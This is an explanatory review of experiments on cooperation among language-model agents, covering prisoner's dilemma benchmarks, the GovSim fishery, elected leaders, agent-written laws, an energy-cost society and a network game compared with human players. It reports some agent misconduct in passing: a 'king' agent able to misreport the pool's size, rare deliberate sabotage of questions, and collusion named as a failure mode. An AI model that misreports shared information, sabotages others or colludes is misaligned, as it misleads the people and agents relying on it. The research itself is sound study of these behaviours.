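# Cooperation among language-model agents and whether it survives competition

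## What cooperation means in these experiments and how it is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. An LLM agent is a model that is given a role, a goal and a record of events, and that repeatedly chooses actions. Researchers place groups of these agents in games, simulated communities, markets and shared software projects to see whether they cooperate. This matters in practice because developers build and test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will soon interact with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) called on the field to close this gap.

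This research examines whether agents cooperate better than people and their institutions do, and whether that cooperation lasts when agents compete or when only the successful ones remain. It also examines whether the cooperation comes from strategic reasoning or from habits learned from human text.

In these experiments, an agent cooperates when it gives up something to help the group, and defects when it takes the action that serves only itself. The choice matters in a social dilemma, where each party gains by not contributing, yet all are better off if all contribute. A party free-rides when it benefits from others' contributions without contributing.

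### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players and two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker. With small numbers the game looks like this (the row player's points come first):

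| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, uses these payoffs. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two, so it is a dominated action, one that leaves the player worse off than another action whatever the others do. Two players who both see this will defect and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

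The argument assumes that the player's only goal is to score points. Experimenters usually try to make that true by instruction. For example, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total. If a model cooperates in a single round under that instruction, it has either failed to find the best action or is acting on a goal that was not in the prompt, and an observer cannot tell which from the move alone.

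### How a language model becomes a player

Researchers usually convert the payoff table into a prompt in ordinary language, according to *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The *CoopEval* prompt states the goal, names the two actions A0 and A1, and gives the points for each of the four outcomes. In a repeated game, it adds the recent history and the chance of another round. The model replies with its reasoning, then a line in a fixed format that assigns a percentage to each action. A program picks an action at random using those percentages, calculates the points, adds the moves to the history, which is the model's only record of earlier rounds, and sends the next prompt.

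Small decisions in this loop, such as how to handle a reply the program cannot read, can shift the measured rate of cooperation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) retries once and counts a second unreadable reply as defection, while *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the prompt until the model gives a valid choice. A model that often garbles its format would look more selfish under the first rule.

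The wording of the prompts differs even more. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the iterated prisoner's dilemma, calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", and suggests that the player think about strategies like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) labels the actions GREEN and BROWN, so that the model is less likely to recognise the game and answer from what it has read about it. Some designs also let the players communicate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), each player may send one short message before every choice, and the prompt states that either player can occasionally take an action it did not intend.

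### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Defection wins a single round because nothing follows it. Now let the same two players meet again with probability δ after every round, and let both follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once. After that the other player defects forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, for 1 point a round:

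3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ), and multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives

δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2.

The threshold is one half because defecting gains one point today and loses one point in every later round. Defection therefore stops being worthwhile once the players can expect at least one later round, which happens at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues used, steady cooperation is worth 10 points and defection 7. Many other studies use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives the same threshold, (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. A player that cares about its rank as well as its points has a different threshold.

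The derivation needs an uncertain ending. If both players know that round ten is the last, they should defect in it, since no punishment can follow. Round nine then can't influence round ten, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists who study people avoid this by deciding at random whether play continues, as Dal Bó did in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, with fixed-length games as controls. Tewolde and colleagues adapted this method for models. They announced an 80% chance of another round but always ran fifteen rounds, and weighted each round's points by the probability of reaching it. This keeps random variation in game length from affecting the scores. They also showed the models only the last three rounds, which slightly weakens the threat of punishment. A defector punished for only three rounds would still lose an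 expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, compared with the one point gained by defecting.

Above the threshold, cooperation among selfish players is possible but not guaranteed, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. Repetition is one cooperation mechanism, meaning an addition to a game that can make it in a selfish player's interest to cooperate. *CoopEval* compares it with three others: reputation, mediators and contracts.

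### Better than people, or better than their institutions?

To compare models with people, researchers usually take a game that human subjects have already played and have models play it under the same rules. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* presents its game just as an earlier human experiment did, and *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* reuses the social networks from a different one.

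This is a sound way to compare models with strangers in a laboratory. Those strangers typically play anonymously, for small sums, and cannot sign an agreement or take a cheat to court. Outside the laboratory, people rely on rules, sanctions, reputations, contracts and courts. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of economic models, Wolitzky (2022) emphasised that the scope of cooperation depends on how people's interactions are structured, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A group of agents that outscores anonymous pairs of students might still do worse than a fishing cooperative with quotas and inspectors.

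Studying the role of institutions would require a different design. An experiment could compare people using their usual institutions with agents using theirs, or give both groups the same ones, such as a fine for free-riders or an enforceable contract. It would then measure how much of the available gain each group secures. Most studies compare agents only with human strangers, so "more cooperative than humans" usually means more cooperative than people without their institutions.

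Theory also cannot substitute for the human baseline. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with robot opponents, notes that human subjects sometimes cooperate in a single round, and that a significant proportion always defect in repeated games where grim trigger could be an equilibrium. A model that departs from the equilibrium may therefore be closer to human behavior or further from it.

More cooperation is not always better. It can harm others, so a high cooperation score means little unless we also know whom the cooperation harms. For example, sellers who agree on high prices are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. Cooperation among some parties that harms others is called collusion, and Hammond and colleagues class it as a failure alongside conflict.

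### Competition, mixed groups and selection

The simplest experiment is self-play, in which all players are copies of one model. Self-play can't distinguish a model that cooperates unconditionally from one that would retaliate at the first defection, because each earns 2 points a round against its copy. Against a player that always defects, the unconditional cooperator earns 0 in every round, while a tit-for-tat player earns 0 only in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

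For this reason, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses both self-play and a second setup in which a single model faces four fixed programs. One plays tit-for-tat, one chooses at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. The program that always cooperates tests whether the model exploits a partner that never retaliates, and the one that always defects tests whether the model stops cooperating. Fixed programs are still a narrow set of opponents. A group of players running on different models is closer to what agents would meet in use, and Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible pairing of their six models in the two-player games.

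Competition can also work over time. Users switch to the model that earns more, and companies copy the prompts that did well. Selection is any process of this kind, in which models, prompts or strategies that earn more become more common. The standard way to calculate its effect is replicator dynamics: types that earn more than the average grow as a share of the population, and types that earn less shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the rule for a large population whose members meet at random. If p is the share of cooperators, W their average payoff and W̄ the average payoff of everyone, the next generation's share is

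p′ = p × W / W̄.

In the single-round dilemma, if half the population initially cooperates, cooperators earn 1 on average, defectors 2 and the population as a whole 1.5. The cooperators' share therefore falls from a half to a third, then to a sixth, and then to about one in twenty, while the average payoff falls from 1.5 towards 1. Defectors earn exactly one point more than cooperators at every mixture, so cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start.

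Repeating the game changes the result. With an 80% chance of another round, two grim-trigger players earn 10 each on average, and two permanent defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a grim-trigger player, the defector earns 7 and the grim-trigger player 4. Grim trigger's share of the population therefore grows when it is above a quarter and shrinks when it is below. Whether selection destroys cooperation depends on the rules of the game and the initial mix of players.

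Tewolde and colleagues treated the six models as the types and ran the calculation for a thousand steps, starting from equal shares. This kind of calculation reweights games that the models have already played. The models don't learn during it and no new strategy can appear, so any cooperation that survives has been tested only against those six models. Adding an agent designed to exploit the survivors would be a harder test.

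### Strategy or habit

The third question is why the agents behave as they do, and the two explanations, strategy and imitation, make different predictions. A strategic player looks for a best response, the plan that earns it the most given what the others do. Its play should change when the payoffs, the chance of another round or the partner changes, but not when only the wording does. A player that imitates human text should follow the wording and any familiar pattern, and change little when the incentives change. A default is behaviour that stays nearly the same when the incentives change.

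Experimenters can therefore hold one side fixed and vary the other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* keeps the game and its payoffs constant but changes the persona format, the framing of the instructions and the memory format. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff by the same factor, such as 0.1. This doesn't change how the actions rank, so a player that simply maximises expected points has no reason to change its choice. Experimenters can also use an unfamiliar game. The sample prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has lopsided payoffs such as 4.2 and 8.9, for which a model is unlikely to have a stock answer.

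Neutral labels are weaker protection when the game is well known, because a model can still recognize it from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues quote a response in which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, looks at the payoffs for A0 and A1, identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma", works through the algebra and defects. It is hard to tell whether the model defected because it recognized the game or because of its calculation.

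Such written reasoning is some evidence, and reasoning models produce plenty of it because developers train them to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. But a model can write a textbook justification for a move it would have made anyway. As a partial check, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* has each agent declare its intended strategy before the first round, so that researchers can compare the declaration with the agent's moves.

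Reacting to a partner's moves does not show that a model is calculating payoffs either. Tit-for-tat is among the most written-about strategies in game theory, so a model could copy it from its training text and punish every defection without ever comparing two payoffs. Changing the chance of another round distinguishes copying from calculation. If that chance falls from 80% to 30%, steady cooperation with a partner who punishes with grim trigger is worth about 2.9 points, and defection about 3.4. A player that calculates should then defect from the start, while one that has only learned the pattern will keep cooperating.

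## A shared fishery and other simulated communities with scarce resources

What users take from a fishery, pasture or aquifer today determines how much they can take later. In 1968, Garrett Hardin popularized the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for the ruin of such shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had avoided it, some for centuries, by making and enforcing their own rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) gives LLM agents the same problem. Its simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), has become the standard test of whether a group of agents can look after a resource with nobody in charge.

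### How the fishery works

Five agents, all copies of one model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each simulated month runs as follows:

1. Every agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out the five catches at once and publishes what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

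If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run counts as survival if the lake lasts twelve months. Two other versions, one with a pasture and one with a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

Because the fish double, a catch is sustainable if it leaves at least half the stock. From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons in total, or 10 each. The other 50 tons double back to 100, and over a year each agent catches 120 tons. If each agent takes 15 tons instead, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and the sustainable catch drops to 5 tons each. Going back to 10 tons each would then empty the lake. If the agents take 20 tons each in the first month, they empty the lake immediately and catch nothing after that.

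A single agent still has a reason to overfish. If one agent takes an extra ton from a full lake, 49 tons remain and grow to 98. To bring the lake back to 100 tons, the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If the agents share that reduction equally, each catches 0.4 tons less, so the overfisher still comes out 0.6 tons ahead. If all five take an extra ton, each must catch two tons less the next month, for a net loss of one ton each.

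### What the models of 2024 did

Most of the models emptied the lake almost immediately. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of the three versions of the simulation. Of the thirteen in their main results, eight never kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did best, doing so in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40% and the open-weight Qwen-110B in 20%. Many of the failing groups averaged 20 tons per agent for the whole run, which is what five agents each get by dividing up the full lake in the first month.

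Piatti and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor foresight. When they asked each model to choose a harvest alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test made their resources last longer in the simulation.

Discussion prevented some overuse. When the researchers removed the discussion step for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by about 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But these limits were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to about 35. In some runs, the group persuaded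 the newcomer to catch less.

Piatti and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, which helped groups survive four months longer on average. The sentence used a version of what moral philosophers call universalization, judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the exact catch above which the stock would shrink, so the agents didn't have to calculate it. That number probably mattered more than the moral idea. In a later replication, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

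### What held up in 2025

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with eight of the original models. They were limited to three runs per setup, but the same models passed and failed as in the original study. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o survived every time, and the others emptied the lake within two months. GPT-4o survived partly by underfishing, with each agent catching 71 tons out of a possible 120.

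The added sentence worked again for most models. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models went from collapse to full survival, although two older Llama 2 models still failed in the first month. GPT-4o-mini, which the original study had not included, emptied the lake in one month without the sentence and caught the maximum 120 tons per agent with it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, caught 119 tons per agent without the sentence.

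Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game, so that housemates must spend effort removing rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. They describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and GPT-4o-mini, which had all failed at the fishery, kept the house livable for twelve months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The difference suggests that the models relied on what people write about household chores, where a rota is a familiar solution, rather than on the payoffs.

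Mixed groups did worse as the number of weak members rose. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents out of five, the group survived in one of three runs, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. GPT-4o-mini cut its catch once the others proposed a limit, but the agents fish before they first talk, and by then the damage could be too great. Groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although groups of only GPT-4 Turbo agents survived every run. A model's score in self-play therefore does not reliably predict how it will do in a group with a weaker model.

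### Newer models and harder conditions

Later models often preserve a resource when all agents have equal power and the resource is plentiful. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in groups of four sharing a pool worth $120 that doubles each round. With equal power and no discussion, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B survived all twelve rounds in all five runs. The game is easier than GovSim, though, because each agent's score also includes a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 gains one point but immediately loses three quarters of a point.

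Fewer groups survived when one agent, which Borah called the king, moved last and had no limit on its catch. GPT-5 groups now collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average, and o3 groups survived in two of five runs. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash groups still survived every time. Across the eleven models, the survival rate fell by 72.7% compared with the game among equals, and by 87.3% if the king could also misreport the size of the pool.

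Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds. Each chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain these collapses. In the runs that survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, which suggests strategy. The prompt stated how many rounds remained, so a player who cares only about points should do this.

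Scarcity can lead even equal agents to overuse a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that refills fastest at an intermediate level. All four ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. The agents could not talk or see each other's withdrawals, and each was instructed to keep its own service running. All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within what it could replace. When demand exceeded this by 20%, the agents requested more than the reserve could replace from the first round, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest.

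The models failed at self-interest as well as cooperation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models acted more like players who put little weight on the future, even though they were instructed to maintain their own service over time.

### Leaders, laws and punishment

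In GovSim the agents can agree on a limit, but nothing enforces it. Several studies from 2026 add institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested the mildest of these, an elected leader, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents in a group of eight were candidates, with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each of six cycles, the candidates wrote plans for the resource, the other agents voted, and everyone received the winner's plan as guidance. Each agent still chose its own catch, and the regrowth rate varied at random.

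Groups with elections survived 128.6% longer and harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups. In the main GPT-4o condition, their survival rate was 63%, compared with zero for leaderless groups. GPT-4o had survived every fishery run in the 2025 reproduction, so its survival depends heavily on group size and on how predictable the regrowth is.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from voting, because the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while the groups with elections also included altruistic and prosocial candidates. GPT-4o groups with an appointed, permanent prosocial leader, whose persona valued the group's welfare alongside its own, survived in 90% of runs and harvested more than the groups with elections. With a permanent competitive leader, they never survived. Elections mainly protected groups from keeping a bad leader, because voters favoured candidates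 who put the group first and often gave competitive ones no votes. Faulkner and colleagues also found that harvests were less equal under elected leaders than under a permanent prosocial one.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in the fishery write laws as short Python programs. The system tested each law on a copy of the lake and showed the agents a preview of its effects. Laws that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. A law could cap catches, fine agents, move fish between accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 tons a round to stay in the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, in five runs each.

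When the lake could feed everyone, letting groups make their own laws seemed to help. The share of groups that lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. This is suggestive at best, since there were only 40 runs of each kind and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Even with newer models, groups without laws still failed by this measure almost half the time, although the lake yielded 50 tons and they needed only 35.

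Laws made almost no difference under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until even a full lake yielded only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without laws did. The agents understood the arithmetic well enough to propose expelling members, but they rarely agreed to it. Across all conditions, laws whose preview named the agents to be expelled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Many would have expelled more agents than a shortfall of one member's food would suggest. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals naming agents to be expelled would have removed at least two.

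Rehm then changed what the voters saw. A law won 8.3% of votes when it expelled an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, but 54.7% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters saw the full code, and most of them mentioned the expulsion in their explanations. Wording mattered just as much. In the harshest version, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a one-sentence note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. The state of the lake had a much smaller effect. Without any note, acceptance rose from 4% in a plentiful lake to 34% in the harshest one.

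In the harshest version, letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%, as did starting with 100 tons in the treasury. Every success with longer reasoning involved a smaller group. In ten of the eleven successes with the treasury reserve, all five members survived because the agents passed laws to share it out. Letting one agent pass laws on its own raised the rate only to 15%.

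All these agents knew how their catches turned into points. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this information, partly because a model might otherwise retrieve a known strategy from its training text. Their agents chose how hard to fish and learned the consequences only from the results. They also saw how some of the others were doing, could pay to punish one of them, and voted each round on a shared norm written in plain language. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount per round and would starve if it fished too little. A run ended when the fish ran out or any agent starved.

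Most groups collapsed before the limit of 50 rounds. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best of the seven models and often reached the limit when fish regrew quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious norms in the same setting and lasted about 30 rounds. Some smaller models survived longer when they started with selfish norms, because groups that started out altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved. When fish regrew slowly, starting with altruistic norms helped the larger models, but the smaller ones collapsed early with either starting norm.

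Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither learn from each other's results nor vote on a norm lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from each other lasted about 18, and groups that could only vote lasted about 27. Learning from others can backfire because the agent that looks most successful this month may be the one overfishing. The effect of punishment among LLM agents remains unclear because the researchers tested its removal only with simple rule-based programs. Cooperation among those programs collapsed faster when punishment was switched off partway through a run. Public goods games with a choice of sanctions test the effect of punishment more directly.

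### When thinking uses up the resource

In the fishery, an agent can deliberate for as long as it likes at no cost. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for every token, the small unit of text that a model generates. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. The cost of a call to a model is

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units of energy and a 9-billion one 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents who answer the same question correctly split the reward. Each day they recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses to attempt a question, donate or do nothing.

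The group consisted of five different small models, three with about 4 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 9 billion. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in the competitive setting and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative setting. Each setting had five runs of 30 days.

| | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average days active, three smaller models | 30, 30, 30 | 23.8, 30, 28.8 |
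| Average days active, 8B and 9B models | 14.0, 5.2 | 19.2, 10.4 |
| Energy earned per unit spent, smaller models | 1.39, 1.13, 1.42 | 0.71, 0.91, 0.86 |
| Energy earned per unit spent, 8B and 9B models | 0.55, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.36 |
| Most frequent donor's share of actions spent donating | 0% | 29% |

Under competition, no agent donated energy. The three smaller models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones, which wrote more and used more energy per token, soon shut down. Under cooperation, the smaller models kept donating energy to revive the larger ones, and some of the donors shut down as a result. The agents' combined active days were about 109 out of 150 under competition and 112 under cooperation, so cooperation mostly shifted active days from the efficient agents to the inefficient ones.

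The donations also served the stated goal badly. The 9-billion-parameter model gained only 0.36 units of energy for each unit it used, so the group lost most of the energy donated to it. An agent maximising the total should have stopped reviving it. The donors' behaviour looks more like a habit of helping whoever is in trouble than a calculation, although five runs with small models aren't enough to establish this.

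Unlike in the fishery, discussion reduced survival here. Without the daily recommendations, agents attempted the same question more often, but they saved so much energy that survival rose to about 133 agent-days under competition and 143 under cooperation. Open sabotage was rare. When Hansen and colleagues let agents use 10 units to ruin a question for everyone, only one model did so, four times in all and only under competition. But agents in the competitive setting more often recommended the same question to several others, which would have made those agents split the reward.

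### Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared commons that had failed with long-lasting ones, including Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village lands and Spanish irrigation systems. It identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. The simulations reproduce some of these conditions.

| Ostrom's condition | In the simulations |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: who may use the resource | The program fixes the membership. In GovSim's newcomer test, the group could not refuse entry. |
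| Rules that fit local conditions | Agents set catch limits for their own lake, by agreement or by law. |
| Users take part in making the rules | Agents vote on norms in the game by Gupta and colleagues and on binding laws in the one by Rehm. |
| Monitoring | GovSim publishes every catch accurately and for free. Under Faulkner and colleagues, only the leader sees the true figures and may misreport them. |
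| Sanctions that start small and grow | Agents can fine or punish in two of the studies, but no study tests a graduated scale. |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Agents can talk, but there is no mediator or court. |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | There are no outside authorities. |
| Larger systems organised in layers | Absent, since each simulation has a single small group. |

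None of these studies puts people and agents in the same game with the same institutions. Piatti and colleagues left adding human players to future work, so they have no human result to compare with their 53.3%. Ostrom's cases don't provide one either, because she selected them to explain success and failure, not to measure how often human commons survive. The closest match is the experiment that Borah adapted, which Ostrom worked on with James Cox and James Walker. Their subjects were anonymous, had no way to enforce an agreement and played only once, while Borah's models played twelve rounds. Borah's results can therefore be compared only loosely with the behavior of strangers in a laboratory, and they can't be compared with that of a village that has managed its pasture for generations.

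GovSim's agents automatically get perfect catch records, whereas a real fishing community has to pay inspectors or watch its own members. But the agents have at most a few dozen rounds to develop institutions, while the communities Ostrom studied had decades or centuries to find out which rules worked.

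## The same network game played by people and by language models

Unlike the fishery simulations, a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a network has been run with both people and language models. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran it with 1,229 people in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put LLM agents in the same positions under the same rules.

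### What people did

The players were final-year students aged 17 and 18 from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. The researchers placed 625 of them on a square grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 on an irregular network, where people had between 2 and 16. In each round, a player chose one action towards all neighbours at once and earned points from each of them:

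| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 10 | 0 |

A player earns nothing from a defecting neighbour whether they cooperate or defect, so defecting never lowers their score for that round. With three cooperating neighbours and one defector, a player earns 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. In a 59-round control condition, they got new neighbours every round. With fixed neighbours, cooperation started at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical, although many theoretical models had predicted more cooperation on the irregular one.

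Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues traced this to how the students reacted to one another. Some nearly always cooperated and some hardly ever did. Others were "moody conditional cooperators". After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when more neighbours had, and if anything were less likely to. The neighbours' earnings made no detectable difference.

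### What the agents did

The 2026 researchers gave nine open-weight models instructions based on the original experiment. They told each agent to maximise its own earnings and said that its neighbours were human, although the neighbours were other agents. They report that this framing substantially changed the agents' behaviour.

On the grid, the nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4, a Meta model, came closest to the human data, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. With nine models to choose from, one could come close to the human average by luck, so the similar averages are weak evidence. Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents also fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. This similarity is somewhat better evidence, although the choice of model may have favoured it too. On the grid, the correlation between the human and simulated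 curves was 0.61, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28.

The table gives the average cooperation rate in each condition. The number in brackets is the standard deviation of individuals' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
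| Grid, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

### Equal averages, different players

Two groups of ten players can both cooperate 40% of the time on average but respond differently to expulsion. For example, group A might have four players who always cooperate and six who never do, while in group B every player cooperates at random in 40% of rounds. If each group expels its two least cooperative members, group A's rate rises to 50%, while group B's stays at about 40%. Anyone who used group B as a stand-in for group A would wrongly conclude that expulsion doesn't raise cooperation.

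On the grid, the agents looked more like group B than the students did. If all 625 players had cooperated at random with the same probability, their cooperation rates over 51 rounds would have had a spread of 6 to 7 points. The agents' spread was 6.9 points, about what chance would produce. The students' spread was 17 points, so they differed from one another by more than chance explains.

The irregular network is a partial exception, because with fixed neighbours the spread among agents there was almost equal to the spread among students. Agents on that network had different numbers of neighbours and so received different prompts, which may be why they behaved differently from one another. The students' cooperation did not clearly depend on how many neighbours they had, so their spread could have a different cause.

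The agents reacted to their neighbours, but differently from the students. The researchers estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. For players on the grid who had just cooperated, the human and simulated probabilities typically differed by about 40 percentage points. For those who had just defected, they differed by about 24 points, and the simulated trend was the opposite of the human one. Twenty repeated runs gave nearly the same curves.

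Such different rules can produce the same average because errors after one kind of move can offset errors after the other. Suppose players cooperate with probability a after cooperating and b after defecting. Once the share of cooperators, x, settles down, it satisfies

x = a × x + b × (1 − x), so x = b / (1 − a + b).

A third of the players cooperate in each round both when a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 and when a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Players in the first case tend to repeat their move, while those in the second tend to switch after cooperating.

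The researchers also replaced some agents with players that chose at random, since some of the students may have played that way. As the share of random players on the grid rose from zero to 90%, the error after a cooperative move fell steadily from about 40 points to 3.5. By this measure, the population with the most random players matched people best, so a close match on one statistic is poor evidence that a simulation reproduces how people decide.

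### Do fixed neighbours help?

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that keeping the same neighbours helps people cooperate under a particular condition. They arranged players on a ring with k neighbours each. A cooperator paid a cost c for every neighbour, and each neighbour received a benefit b. Evolutionary theory predicted that cooperation would last if

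b / c > k.

A cooperator gives up c × k points in total, so when the condition holds, it gets more than that from a single cooperating neighbour. With two neighbours, c = 10 and b = 60, it gives up 20 points and gets 60 from one that cooperates. With six neighbours, c = 10 and b = 40, it gives up 60 points and gets only 40 from one that cooperates.

In an online experiment with 1,163 people, cooperation stabilised when the condition held, but kept declining when it did not or when the researchers reshuffled the players every round. When the condition held, cooperators ended up next to one another, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

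Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs, and tended to alternate between high and low cooperation from round to round. GPT-4 responded somewhat to the payoffs, but it cooperated more with reshuffled partners than with fixed ones, the reverse of what people did. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every network condition.

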